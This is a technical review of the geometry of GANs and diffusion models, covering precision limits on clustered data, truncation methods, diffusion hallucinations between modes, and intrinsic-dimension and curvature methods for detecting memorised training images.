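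Increasing the stretch to a factor of 200 would also help, cutting the 4% to 0.4%. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) prove in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* that GANs and VAEs need a large maximum stretch to fit clustered data well. But developers often limit the stretch to keep training stable, which can make the fit less accurate.

### More dimensions and more clusters

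*Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument to latent spaces of any dimension. Its two measures are precision, the share of generated samples that lie within the set of real data, and recall, the share of real data that lie within the set of generated outputs.

Let D be the smallest distance between clusters and L the generator's Lipschitz constant, the most it can stretch distances. Codes for different clusters must then be at least D/L apart. If we widen each cluster's set of codes by ε = D/(2L) in every direction, the widened sets still do not overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that this widening adds the least probability when the original set is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. For two clusters, the best arrangement is therefore two half-spaces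 with a flat slab between them. This is equivalent to the one-dimensional example, so extra latent dimensions don't reduce the 4%.

Applied to M equally common clusters, the argument gives

precision ≤ M · Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/M) − ε).

With D/L = 0.1, as in the example, the limit is 96.0% for two clusters, 91.5% for ten and 84.4% for a thousand. Tanielian and colleagues prove a related bound that falls to zero as the number of clusters grows, but it falls slowly. Even a million clusters would allow a precision of 78%. The distance between clusters can matter more than the number of clusters. In Tanielian and colleagues' two-dimensional experiments, precision came close to zero with only 25 clusters, spaced 27 units apart.

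*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes how to avoid the problem by either splitting the latent space into separate pieces, for example with a mixture of Gaussians, or training several generators that each learn their own part of the data.

### Removing samples with a large Jacobian

Tanielian and colleagues instead keep the generator and discard suspicious samples. A generator that produces few samples in the gap must cross it quickly, so its Jacobian should be large there. They rank samples by the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, whose square is the sum of the squared singular values, and reject a fixed share with the highest norms. To avoid computing the whole Jacobian, they add small random vectors εᵢ of variance σ² per coordinate to the code and use

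‖J‖²_F ≈ (1/N) Σ ‖G(z + εᵢ) − G(z)‖² / σ².

Ten random vectors were enough for consistent results. The table shows the effect on a GAN trained on three sets of small images. Each cell gives precision and then recall, in per cent.

| Method | MNIST, digits | Fashion-MNIST, clothing | CIFAR-10, objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 91.2 / 93.7 | 86.3 / 88.2 | 74.3 / 70.3 |
| Reject the highest 10% | 92.5 / 92.9 | 88.6 / 86.6 | 76.0 / 69.4 |
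| Reject the highest 20% | 93.3 / 91.8 | 89.8 / 84.9 | 76.9 / 68.6 |
| Mixture of Gaussians as latent space | 89.0 / 93.6 | 88.5 / 85.3 | 71.5 / 69.8 |
| Several generators | 93.4 / 92.3 | 87.4 / 88.1 | 74.1 / 65.7 |

Rejecting 20% of the samples raised precision by 2.1 to 3.5 points and lowered recall by 1.7 to 3.3 points. The method is therefore less selective than the theory might suggest. By these figures, only about 17% of the rejected MNIST digits were outside the real data, compared with 8.8% of all generated digits. The norm is also high where a generator produces varied but realistic images, and rejecting those reduces diversity.

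A simpler method, the truncation trick used with BigGAN, draws codes from closer to the centre of the latent space. This can increase the share of samples that fall in a gap. In the one-dimensional example, keeping only codes between −1 and 1 raises that share from 4.0% to 5.8%, because the gap is at the centre. On BigGAN, Tanielian and colleagues found that Jacobian truncation could give a better trade-off between precision and recall for varied classes such as bubbles and house finches, while the simpler trick worked particularly well for more uniform classes such as parachutes. The Jacobian therefore adds information that distance from the centre lacks, at least for some classes.

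### The best arrangement of clusters

With three or more clusters, how the generator divides the latent space among them also matters. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues, 2022) uses a theorem published by Milman and Neeman in 2022 to identify which division of a Gaussian space into m equally likely regions has the smallest total boundary, weighted by the density of codes. If the space has at least m − 1 dimensions, this division is a "simplicial cluster", in which m points are placed around the origin at equal distances from each other and every code is assigned to its nearest point.

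For three clusters in a two-dimensional latent space, this gives three 120° sectors that meet at the origin. Their weighted boundary is 0.60, compared with 0.73 for three parallel strips. If the transition at each boundary is 0.1 wide in latent space, about 6.0% of samples fall in the gaps between clusters when the regions are sectors, compared with 7.3% when they are strips.

Issenhuth and colleagues prove that when the maximum stretch is large enough, some generator with this arrangement comes as close as desired to the best possible precision. The proof assumes that the clusters are equally common balls with roughly equidistant centres, and that the generator produces each equally often. It does not show that the arrangement is unique. When three clusters lay almost on a line, which breaks the assumption about distances, a GAN learned two nearly parallel boundaries instead.

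Gaps between clusters are harder to establish in real images. Issenhuth and colleagues grouped the images in each of three datasets by applying k-means to features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. A linear classifier then identified the groups with 92.7% to 98.1% accuracy. But k-means always places flat boundaries between its groups, so a linear classifier would also do well on a single cloud of points with no gaps.

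They tested whether trained GANs approach the best arrangement by measuring how well a linear model could predict an image's class from its latent code. Its accuracy was 90% for MNIST and 65% to 71% for CIFAR-10. As they widened the generator, the linear model's accuracy rose with the GAN's precision, with correlations of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100. However, they compared only five widths, and a wider generator may improve both measures for other reasons. Flat boundaries are also weak evidence for a simplicial cluster, since parallel strips have them too. The CIFAR-100 models had 64 latent dimensions for 100 classes, so if each class is a cluster, the theorem does not apply to them.

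Their truncation method builds the arrangement into training. It chooses m equally spaced unit vectors uᵢ and accepts a code only if

maxᵢ (z · uᵢ) > τ,

which removes codes near the boundaries. A high enough threshold τ splits the latent space into separate pieces, so the connectedness argument no longer applies. An extra loss early in training encourages the generator to use the pieces for different kinds of image. The next table compares the method with Jacobian truncation on TransGAN, a GAN built from transformer layers, again with precision first and recall second.

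| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 72.8 / 62.6 | 64.2 / 63.1 | 75.7 / 60.1 |
| Jacobian truncation | 73.3 / 61.2 | 64.8 / 62.9 | 78.1 / 57.6 |
| Simplicial truncation | 74.9 / 59.2 | 65.6 / 61.5 | 77.8 / 60.1 |

STL-10 was the only dataset on which the new method raised precision without lowering recall. On CIFAR-10, recall fell by 3.4 points and FID worsened slightly, from 8.9 to 9.2. The modest gains suggest that gaps between clusters account for only part of the poor samples, or that the method removes only some of those gaps.

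### Samples between clusters in diffusion models

A diffusion model with a deterministic sampler is also a continuous map from a connected latent space, but it can stretch that space far more. The stretching compounds across steps, so 50 steps that each stretch the same direction by a factor of 1.2 stretch it by a factor of about 9,100. Salmona and colleagues found in experiments that diffusion models did not share the limitation of GANs and VAEs.

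A small example shows how extreme the stretch can be. Let the data form two equally common Gaussian clusters at −1 and 1, each with standard deviation σ. An exact one-dimensional sampler keeps points in order, so its stretch at any point is the density of codes divided by the density of data. At the midpoint between the clusters, this is

σ · exp(1/(2σ²)),

or about 5 × 10²⁰ for σ = 0.1. Such a sampler would cross the gap so fast that almost no samples would fall in it.

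Real samplers use a learned approximation of the score function. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on 50,000 numbers from three narrow Gaussian clusters at 1, 2 and 3. Some of the 100 million samples it generated fell between neighbouring clusters, where the data distribution has almost no probability. These samples became rarer with more training data, more sampling steps or a wider gap between clusters. On a two-dimensional grid of 25 clusters, they appeared only between nearest neighbours.

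Replacing the learned score with the true one removed all of these samples, good evidence that errors in the learned score caused them. In the example with clusters at −1 and 1, the true score has a slope of (1 − σ²)/σ⁴ at the midpoint, or 9,900 for σ = 0.1. The network learns a gentler slope, so it pushes samples away from the midpoint too weakly. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) supports this explanation. In a similar experiment there, smoother learned scores gave more samples between clusters.

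The evidence is weaker for images. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on drawings that contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of its outputs contained two copies of the same shape. Such an image is not a pixel average of two training images, so they looked for interpolation in the network's internal features. Their evidence is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot in which the images with two squares lie between two groups of normal images, but t-SNE does not reliably preserve distances between groups. They also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands, and some of its outputs had extra or missing fingers. They attributed these errors to interpolation by analogy with the duplicated shapes, but did not test this directly.

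They also built a detector from the predicted clean image, which the sampler computes at every step. It flags a sample if this prediction keeps changing over a chosen range of steps. The detector caught 95% of the drawings with duplicated shapes and kept 95% of the valid ones. Since only about 5% of the drawings were faulty, about half of those it rejected would be valid. On 88 normal hands and 40 faulty ones, it caught 80% of the faults and kept 81% of the normal hands. It doesn't require a Jacobian, so it is a natural baseline for geometric detectors.

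Some samples between clusters are intended. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) cites work in which researchers guided a diffusion model to produce intermediate attributes absent from its training data.

### Sharp boundaries in Stable Diffusion

Crossing a gap quickly reduces the number of bad samples, but it also makes the output change abruptly as the code moves. Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, looked for such changes in Dreamshaper 8, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They drew three random noise codes and mixed them,

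z = z₀ + α(z₁ − z₀) + β(z₂ − z₀),

with α and β between 0 and 1, then rescaled each result to a typical length for a noise code. This gives a two-dimensional slice of the latent space. They generated 60,000 images from each of three slices with a deterministic 50-step sampler, always using the prompt "High quality picture, 4k, detailed".

The method estimates the Fisher–Rao metric for α and β. It first estimates which values of α and β could have produced a given image, using distances between the images' CLIP features. It then fits a function log Z(α, β) that reproduces these estimates. The metric is the matrix of second derivatives of log Z. The method was more accurate than two competing methods on two models from statistical physics with known solutions, but Stable Diffusion has no known solution to check the results against.

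Lobashev and colleagues found that the metric changed abruptly along boundaries between regions they call phases. Near one boundary, tiny changes to the code switched the image between a mountain and a lion. Magnifying the boundary revealed similar patterns at ever smaller scales, so they call it fractal. In the finest plot, the α or β values of neighbouring images differed by only 10⁻⁵. They conclude that the sampler's Lipschitz constant diverges at the boundaries.

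The images show extreme sensitivity, but a finite experiment cannot establish that the sensitivity is infinite. Lobashev and colleagues support the claim of infinite sensitivity with a calculation for two Gaussian clusters at −1 and 1. At the midpoint, the rate at which neighbouring samples separate at the end of denoising grows without limit as σ approaches zero, but both this rate and the total stretch are finite for any positive σ. The calculation also gives a single sharp boundary point, so it does not explain a fractal.

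Rounding may explain some of the finest detail. Lobashev and colleagues report magnifying the boundary down to the limit of 16-bit arithmetic, which they give as 10⁻⁸. But 16-bit numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart, and the spacing approaches 10⁻⁸ only near zero. If the codes were in this format, a step of 10⁻⁵ would leave most of their entries unchanged and change a few by much more than 10⁻⁵.

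The boundaries also depend on the method used to compare images. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a network that predicts α and β from the pixels, log Z became smooth and the boundaries disappeared. This network can distinguish any two images from a deterministic sampler, even two similar lions, whereas CLIP mainly responds to changes of subject. Adding a little noise during sampling also blurred the boundaries under CLIP.

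Shortest paths (geodesics) were nearly straight within a phase and bent at the boundaries between phases. Their practical benefit over straight lines was small. Measured in CLIP features, the geodesics averaged 72.3 in length and the straight lines 73.6, with standard deviations of about 4.

Three flat slices cover very little of a latent space with thousands of dimensions, and all three come from one model and one prompt. The prompt doesn't specify a subject, so the starting noise determines whether the image shows a mountain or a lion. Such switches would be less likely with a prompt that specified the subject.

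### Topology during GAN training

Topology describes how many pieces, loops and hollows a shape has, so it could help check whether a generator has reproduced separate clusters. Persistent homology estimates these features from a sample of points. It places a ball around each point, enlarges the balls, and records the sizes at which pieces merge and at which loops and hollows appear and vanish. For example, points at 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1 on a line form two close pairs. The balls within each pair merge almost at once, but the pairs join only when the balls are large enough to bridge the 0.9 gap between them, and this delay indicates two clusters.

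Corradini, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Training dynamics of GANs through the lens of persistent homology*, tracked these records for four small GANs over 400 passes through the training data. The GANs produced 32 × 32 images of digits, animals or faces. The researchers computed the distance between the records for real and generated images, using 100 widely spaced points from each set. The distance for connected pieces jumped when a convolutional GAN trained on the digit 3 began to produce almost identical images, after about 320 passes.

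They argue that topology reveals problems that FID and estimates of dimension miss. The best example is a GAN trained on cats, where FID and the dimension estimate stabilized while the topological distance remained unstable and the images were poor. But when a GAN trained on 3s and 7s collapsed, FID and the dimension estimate also showed it. The researchers judged image quality by eye and did not measure how reliably any of the three measures detected a failure.

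The average distance between neighbouring images, a simpler measure, might have worked as well, but the study did not test it. Loops and hollows contributed little, and the record for connected pieces is equivalent to a list of the link lengths in the shortest network joining all the points. When a GAN produces nearly identical images, these links and the average distance between neighbouring images both shrink. The method also cannot prove that a generator's outputs form separate pieces, because a continuous GAN with a Gaussian latent space always has connected outputs. Separate clusters in a sample show only that few sampled images fell between them.

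## Local dimension and memorised training images

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce images from their training data, which can expose private pictures or infringe copyright. The learned manifold's local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which an image can vary, may help identify these copies. A model that has learned to draw portraits can change the face, the lighting and the background separately, so a portrait can vary in many directions and remain plausible. If the model can produce only one particular photograph, the local intrinsic dimension at that photograph is close to zero.

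A model can copy some features of a training image and vary others. Stable Diffusion, for example, can reproduce an image's layout while varying its colours and textures. A search for similar training images can miss such an output because it may be far from the original in pixel distance, but its local dimension should still be unusually low.

### Overfitting and data that vary little

Ross and colleagues turn this idea into the manifold memorisation hypothesis. They compare the dimension of the learned manifold at an image x, LID_θ(x), with that of the data manifold, LID_*(x). If LID_θ(x) is smaller, the model has overfitted, because it has lost directions in which the real data vary. If the two are equal but low, the model is correct and the data themselves vary in few directions. Ross and colleagues count both cases as memorisation.

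Duplicated training images are an example of the second case. If one poster makes up 1% of the data distribution, even a perfect model will reproduce it in 1% of its outputs. Ross and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, exact duplicates occur in a random sample only where the data manifold has dimension zero. Better generalisation would not solve this problem, and comparing the likelihoods of training and test images would not reveal it. Removing the duplicates would help, whereas overfitting calls for more data or a better model.

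Prompts also affect local dimension, because adding a condition cannot raise the dimension of the data. The prompt "The Great Wave off Kanagawa" leaves a model little to vary even if it has learned the distribution perfectly.

In a small simulation, Ross and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 100 points, some drawn from a circle and the rest repeated copies of its centre. One training point lay alone on a sparse stretch of the circle. The model reproduced both this point and the centre, and the estimated dimension was close to zero at both. But it had overfitted only the isolated point, where the true dimension was 1.

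*Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* uses a narrower definition of memorisation, which includes copying caused by duplicates in the training data but excludes low variation that comes from the content of the data. For example, if a prompt asks for a black background, the background pixels barely vary, even though the model has not copied a training image.

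### Reading dimension from the score function

At low noise, the score function points from a noisy image back towards the manifold, at right angles to it. Suppose the data follow a standard Gaussian along the horizontal axis of a plane and have no vertical variation. After adding noise of standard deviation σ, the score at (x₁, x₂) is

s = (−x₁/(1 + σ²), −x₂/σ²).

Suppose data in the plane follow a standard normal distribution along the horizontal axis, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added in both directions. At σ = 0.1, the Jacobian of the score (the gradient of the log density) is −diag(0.99, 100). As σ shrinks, the first entry stays close to 1 in size, while the second grows as 1/σ². Multiplied by σ², the Jacobian approaches −diag(0, 1), so it loses one rank for each direction tangent to the data. Around a single memorised point, noise spreads equally in all directions, so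 both entries have size 100 at σ = 0.1, and the Jacobian keeps full rank after the same scaling. A generator's Jacobian instead loses rank when the local dimension falls.

Ross and colleagues describe two estimators that use this pattern. The normal bundle method, which Stanczuk and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds noise to an image many times and collects the scores as the columns of a matrix. The rank of this matrix estimates the number of directions that lead off the manifold, and subtracting it from the total number of dimensions D gives the estimated local dimension. Near the origin in the example, a typical score has a horizontal part of about 0.1 and a vertical part of about 10, so the rank is effectively 1 and the estimated dimension is 2 − 1 = 1. As with the dimension estimates for StyleGAN, the answer depends on a cutoff for small singular values. The method is also slow because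 it needs 4D noisy copies, or 65,536 network evaluations for one 512 × 512 image in Stable Diffusion.

Kamkari and colleagues published a faster estimator, FLIPD, in the same year. Near a d-dimensional manifold, noise spreads the probability over D − d extra directions, so the density is proportional to σ^−(D−d). The slope of log-density against log σ is therefore −(D − d), and adding D gives d. FLIPD obtains this slope from the score at one noise level:

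d ≈ D + σ²(tr(∂s/∂x) + ‖s‖²).

In the example, the estimate is 2 + 0.01 × (−100.99) ≈ 0.99 at the origin and 2 + 0.01 × (−200) = 0 at a memorised point. Only the trace takes much computation, and products of the Jacobian with a few random vectors can approximate it.

FLIPD sums contributions from every direction, so small errors can accumulate. Each direction off the manifold contributes about −1. If an image has 3,000 such directions and the network underestimates the curvature along each by 1%, the estimated dimension is too high by 30.

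Osada (2026), in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, instead counts directions. The method uses the eigenvalues λᵢ of −∂s/∂x, the Hessian of the negative log-density:

d ≈ Σ 1/(1 + (|λᵢ|/κ)⁴), with κ = 0.1/σ².

Eigenvalues far below κ count as almost 1, and those far above it as almost 0. In the example κ is 10, so the eigenvalues 0.99 and 100 count as 0.9999 and 0.0001. A 1% error in the larger eigenvalue changes the result by about 0.000004. Running five steps of Lanczos iteration from each of eight random vectors approximates the sum without computing every eigenvalue.

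### Accuracy on data of known dimension

Osada tested the estimators on synthetic manifolds in spaces of up to 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a 32 × 32 colour image. Some datasets mixed manifolds of different dimensions. The table gives the average absolute error in the estimated dimension.

| Total dimensions | Shape | True dimensions | Normal bundle | FLIPD | Hessian filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
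| 100 | Flat | 10, 30, 90 | 1.75 | 0.76 | 1.64 |
| 100 | Curved | 10, 25, 50 | 73.27 | 13.73 | 2.16 |
| 3,072 | Flat | 900 | 2,171.00 | 7.78 | 11.53 |
| 3,072 | Curved | 900 | 2,171.00 | 782.50 | 18.79 |
| 3,072 | Curved | 10, 80, 200 | 2,985.80 | 1,240.89 | 5.19 |

The normal bundle method's error of 2,171 means that it returned about 3,071, treating nearly every direction as part of the manifold. FLIPD was slightly better than the filter on some flat manifolds but failed on curved ones in many dimensions. The comparison favours the older methods because Osada reports each at its best noise level within a range.

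The random approximation made FLIPD faster but less accurate. On manifolds of one to three dimensions in a 784-dimensional space, exact FLIPD took about 120 seconds. With eight random vectors it took 1.3 seconds, but its average error exceeded 12.9. The filter took about half a second, with an error of about 0.6.

The true dimension of photographs is unknown, so one can check only whether the estimates rank the images sensibly. The filter also needs a clear gap between small and large eigenvalues. Osada acknowledges that the usual checks on a trained model may not show whether it has learned the right eigenvalues for complex data.

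### Simple images also have low dimension

Ross and colleagues tested their hypothesis on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of objects and animals. They generated 50,000 images with a diffusion model and another 50,000 with StyleGAN2-ADA, searched for the most similar training images, and labelled the likely copies by hand. In both models, memorised images generally had lower estimated dimension than other images.

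Ross and colleagues applied PCA to each training image's nearest neighbours to estimate the dimension of the data. This dimension was low around images that the models had copied exactly, so they attribute these copies to the data. Around partially copied images, the data had ordinary dimension but the diffusion model's outputs had low dimension, a sign of overfitting. They report these results as histograms, without an AUROC. They also chose the noise level for the diffusion model by checking how well the resulting dimension estimate tracked memorisation in 1,000 samples, so the separation between memorised and other images could be weaker on new images.

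The histograms overlapped because simple images also have low dimension. A small plane in a plain blue sky has few details that can change independently, whether or not the model has copied it. The GAN outputs with the lowest estimated dimension were the simplest images, not necessarily copies. Ross and colleagues divided each estimate by the size of the image's PNG file, since simple images compress to smaller files, and this improved the separation slightly.

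Osada controlled for image simplicity by matching file sizes. Osada identified 126 copies among 200,000 outputs of a CIFAR-10 diffusion model and compared them with originals whose PNG files were within 249 bytes of the copies' average size. The Hessian filter separated the two groups with an AUROC of 99.87%. File size cannot explain this result because the two groups' sizes overlapped heavily.

Osada ran no other detector on the same images, so the experiment does not show that the geometry was necessary. The 126 copies may also include many versions of the same few training images, which would make the test less varied than it looks. Because copies are rare, a threshold that flagged 1% of the non-copies would flag about 2,000 of them and at most 126 copies.

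Simplicity did not explain the low dimension estimates for memorised images in Stable Diffusion 1.5 either. Ross and colleagues compared 86 memorised training images with 4,251 others, including 251 pictures of creatures from the game Tuxemon. The Tuxemon pictures had smaller PNG files than the memorised images but higher estimated dimension. FLIPD gave the memorised images relatively low values even without their captions, which is useful when the caption is unknown. When the caption was available, a simpler quantity, the difference between the scores with and without the caption, seemed to give the strongest signal of memorisation.

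### Comparing scores with and without the prompt

The sampler already computes the conditional and unconditional scores for classifier-free guidance, so calculating their difference takes almost no extra work. Wen and colleagues proposed using the length of this difference to detect memorised images, because such images depend unusually strongly on their prompts. Jeon and colleagues later interpreted the length as the difference in sharpness between the conditional and unconditional densities.

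*Localizing Memorized Regions* explains why the density without the prompt is a suitable baseline. By Bayes' rule, the score difference is the gradient of log p(c | x), where c is the prompt and x the noisy image. A standard identity for Fisher information then gives, for each pixel value xᵢ and averaged over prompts,

(score difference)ᵢ² = (curvature with the prompt)ᵢ − (curvature without it)ᵢ.

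Curvature here means the negative second derivative of the log-density along xᵢ. A plain background causes high curvature with or without the prompt, so the subtraction removes much of it and leaves mainly the extra curvature from overfitting. For a single prompt the equation is only approximate, but it should become more accurate towards the end of denoising.

On this explanation, the baseline works because the model without a prompt has to fit all images at once, and so fits each one less tightly. If so, a less-trained version of the same model should also work as a baseline. The researchers tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.1 as the baseline for version 1.4, and 2.0 as the baseline for 2.1. The score difference detected memorised prompts with AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.993, about the same as with the original baseline.

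### Locating the copied region

These differences can be averaged over an image to detect memorisation, or kept separate to map the copied region. Local dimension alone cannot provide this map, because an image with 64 directions of variation could vary everywhere or only in one 8 × 8 patch, with the rest copied.

The researchers tested the maps against masks of the areas that near-duplicate training images share. They scored each map by intersection over union, which is the area marked in both the map and the mask divided by the area marked in either. A perfect map scores 1. The main competing method, Bright Ending, uses the network's attention to the prompt at the final denoising step.

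In the detection columns below, the first number is the AUROC and the second is the share of memorised prompts caught when 1% of ordinary prompts raise false alarms. The overlap columns give intersection over union for a mixture of copied and original images.

| Method | Detection, SD 1.4 | Detection, SD 2.1 | Overlap, SD 1.4 | Overlap, SD 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature with the prompt only | 0.861 / 8.2% | 0.775 / 0.0% | 0.522 | 0.500 |
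| Bright Ending | 0.886 / 39.0% | 0.945 / 87.7% | 0.564 | 0.956 |
| Curvature difference | 0.997 / 98.2% | 0.995 / 95.0% | 0.953 | 0.866 |
| Score difference | 0.997 / 98.2% | 0.997 / 96.8% | 0.918 | 0.794 |

Curvature without a baseline was a poor detector, and its maps overlapped with the masks no better than marking every pixel in version 1.4 or no pixels in version 2.1. Subtracting the baseline helped a lot. For detection, second derivatives were no better than the score difference, which takes less computation, but they were more useful for locating copied regions.

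Bright Ending had the best overlap in Stable Diffusion 2.1. For the partial copies alone, it scored about the same as the curvature difference (0.933 against 0.943), so its advantage came from marking less in original images. The researchers note that about 85% of the memorised prompts begin with "Shaw Floors" and often produce visually simple floors, which suit Bright Ending. They chose each method's threshold to maximise its overlap on the test images, so all the overlap figures may be optimistic.

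### Changes during denoising

Some methods detect a copy from how it forms. Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, define a memorisation basin as the set of noisy images from which the sampler will produce a copy even if small disturbances of up to a fixed size affect every remaining step. Checking this directly would require many repeated runs, so they look for signs of a basin in the singular values of J = ∂ε/∂x_t, where ε is the network's noise prediction and x_t is the noisy image at step t.

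In a diffusion model trained on 4,096 small CelebA faces, the gap between the largest singular value and the others widened during generation and then closed. Both changes were stronger in runs that ended in copies of training images. The closing of the gap fits the theory, since all the singular values are equal near a memorised point. In the runs that ended in copies, random disturbances also had less effect on the final image after the gap had widened.

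The researchers built two detectors from these observations. One tracks how strongly the singular values recover over the whole run. The other, called Jacobian effective rank, evaluates J only once, at a low-noise state computed from the finished image without adding random noise:

(tr J)² / ‖J‖²_F.

If J has n equal eigenvalues and the rest are zero, this score equals n, so it estimates the number of directions off the manifold. A high score suggests that the image is a copy. In the earlier example, the score is about 1 on the line and 2 at a memorised point.

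The table compares the detectors on 1,000 new images from each of two models. The second model is a rectified flow, a related type that learns the velocity carrying noise to images. Neither model uses prompts, so the score difference is not available.

| Detector | AUROC, diffusion | AUROC, rectified flow | Time, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the score | 0.860 | 0.783 | 0.012 s |
| FLIPD | 0.845 | 0.720 | 0.042 s |
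| Normal bundle | 0.902 | 0.760 | 0.92 s |
| Jacobian effective rank | 0.956 | 0.870 | 0.071 s |
| Recovery over the whole run | 0.823 | 0.912 | 40.9 s |

For the diffusion model, the best detector did not use the trajectory, and the detector that followed it did worst. For the rectified flow, following the trajectory worked best but took far longer. The length of the score, the simplest baseline, outperformed FLIPD in both models. The comparison did not include a plain measure of image complexity such as file size.

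### Preventing copies

If low dimension causes copying, raising it should reduce copying. Ross and colleagues tested this in Stable Diffusion by finding the words in a prompt that most affected the estimated dimension and having GPT-4 rephrase them. This reduced similarity to the training images while preserving the prompt's meaning better than rephrasing random words did, but choosing words by the score difference worked about as well. Adjusting the prompt's embedding to raise the dimension directly often produced chaotic textures. High dimension does not guarantee a good image, because noise can also vary in many directions.

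Jaziri and colleagues penalised the square of the Jacobian's largest singular value during training, using a small random projection of the matrix to limit the computation. In the CelebA model, copies fell from 8.8% of outputs to 1.6%, compared with 4.9% for the best competing method. FID worsened from 54.9 to 59.8, but they argue that removing copies can itself worsen FID, because copies closely match real images. Tests on synthetic data support their view that the penalty does not simply reduce variety. On one mixture of clusters, copying fell from 46.9% to 19.3% while recall rose from 0.757 to 0.963, with a small loss of precision.

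Their second method changes the path of an already trained model. If δ is the change that the network makes to the noisy image at one step, and v is the input direction to which its noise prediction is most sensitive, the method replaces δ with

(I − 2vvᵀ)δ.

This reverses the part of δ along v without changing δ's length. For the most heavily trained models, the share of copies fell from 51.6% to 7.6% in the diffusion model and from 60.2% to 8.0% in the rectified flow. With an approximation of v that takes less compute, the shares were 10.0% and 14.0%, respectively.

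The method also reduced copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4 across 500 memorised prompts, with a modest loss of prompt alignment. It reduced copying further when combined with existing methods and affected ordinary prompts less. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the path along v changed whether the model produced a copy. They do not show that low local dimension caused the copying, because the method acts on a direction that stands out midway through denoising, not on the dimension of the final image.

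### Curvature of the training loss

Developers could also monitor memorisation during training without generating any images. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* estimates memorisation from the sum of squared second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the input image, a different quantity from local dimension. The researchers trained models on 128 to 4,096 images from ImageNet, and on 128 or 10,240 faces from CelebA. With 128 ImageNet images, 99.8% of outputs were copies after 150,000 training steps, while the model trained on 4,096 showed no sustained copying.

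The average curvature at the training images rose as copying increased, but the rise began before any copies appeared, so it does not mark the onset of memorisation. The curvature at held-out images was a better sign, because it separated from the training curvature as copying accelerated. In the ImageNet models, the loss on held-out images, a standard check for overfitting, kept falling and so gave no warning. The researchers suggest stopping training when the relative gap between the two curvatures peaks, but acknowledge that copying is already widespread by then.

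Curvature was much less informative about individual images. When copying began, the copied images had higher curvature than the others. But once the CelebA model was reproducing every training image, an image's curvature did not predict how often it appeared. A measure can therefore track memorisation across a whole model without showing which images are most likely to be reproduced.

To measure the influence of individual images, the researchers retrained two ImageNet models without the ten images that each had copied most. They then compared the old and new models' losses on those images. For much of training, the retrained model's curvature at the removed images roughly followed the difference in loss. Under heavy overfitting, however, the curvature rose while the loss difference kept falling.

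### Testing for membership in the training set

A model can retain information about a training image without reproducing it. Membership inference tests try to determine whether an image was in the training set, often by checking whether the model's loss on it is unusually low. In a latent diffusion model, such a test may work on the compressed image, where changes of the same size can have very different effects after decoding. Rao and colleagues found that this decoder geometry affects membership tests, so the autoencoder can influence a result that is meant to show what the diffusion model has learned. Humayun and colleagues have also used measurements of the decoder to study memorised prompts.

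## Predicting image quality and failed generations

A model can produce a convincing image from one latent code and a blurred or malformed one from another. If the generator's geometry differed between such codes, developers could find likely failures without having people inspect every image. Humayun and colleagues looked for such differences, mainly in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using local scaling, local rank and local complexity as descriptors.

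### Three descriptors

Local scaling, the logarithm of the volume factor, is the sum of the logarithms of the Jacobian's non-zero singular values σᵢ:

ψ = Σ log σᵢ.

Local rank is their soft count of dimensions:

ν = exp(−Σ αᵢ log αᵢ), where αᵢ = σᵢ / Σ σⱼ.

For singular values of 10, 1 and 1, the shares αᵢ are 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08. The local rank is therefore about 1.76, and the local scaling is log 10 ≈ 2.30. Multiplying all three singular values by ten would raise the local scaling to 9.21 but leave the local rank unchanged, because the shares would stay the same.

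Humayun and colleagues define local complexity as the number of linear regions that overlap a small neighbourhood of the code. Finding every region takes too much computation in a large model, so they instead count the boundaries that cross the neighbourhood, which determines the maximum number of regions. Three straight lines, for example, divide a plane into at most seven regions. The count ignores how sharply the generator bends at each boundary, so a neighbourhood with many slight bends scores higher than one with a single sharp bend.

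In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2025) use "local complexity" for a different quantity. They add small random changes to the network's biases and average the density of boundaries over the data, which gives one number for the whole network.

Local scaling has a link to probability. If the generator is one-to-one and p(z) is the density of codes, the density of outputs satisfies

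−log p(x) = ψ − log p(z).

When all codes are equally likely, log p(z) is constant and high local scaling means a rare output. Humayun and colleagues therefore treat local scaling as a substitute for the negative log-likelihood. But the codes that reach Stable Diffusion's decoder come from the denoising network, and some are far more likely than others. Local scaling omits log p(z), the part of the likelihood that the denoising network learned.

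### Resampling a trained GAN

Local scaling was first used to change what a trained GAN produces. Training sets often contain too many images of one kind, such as smiling faces in CelebA, and a generator trained on them reproduces the imbalance. *MaGNET* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2022) corrects this by sampling latent codes with probability proportional to the volume factor, which spreads the outputs evenly over the learned manifold.

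Suppose codes fall equally often in two latent regions of the same size, but the generator maps the second region to four times the output volume of the first. Ordinary sampling then covers the second region's outputs a quarter as densely. Choosing codes from the second region four times as often as from the first evens out the density, and 80% of the images then come from it.

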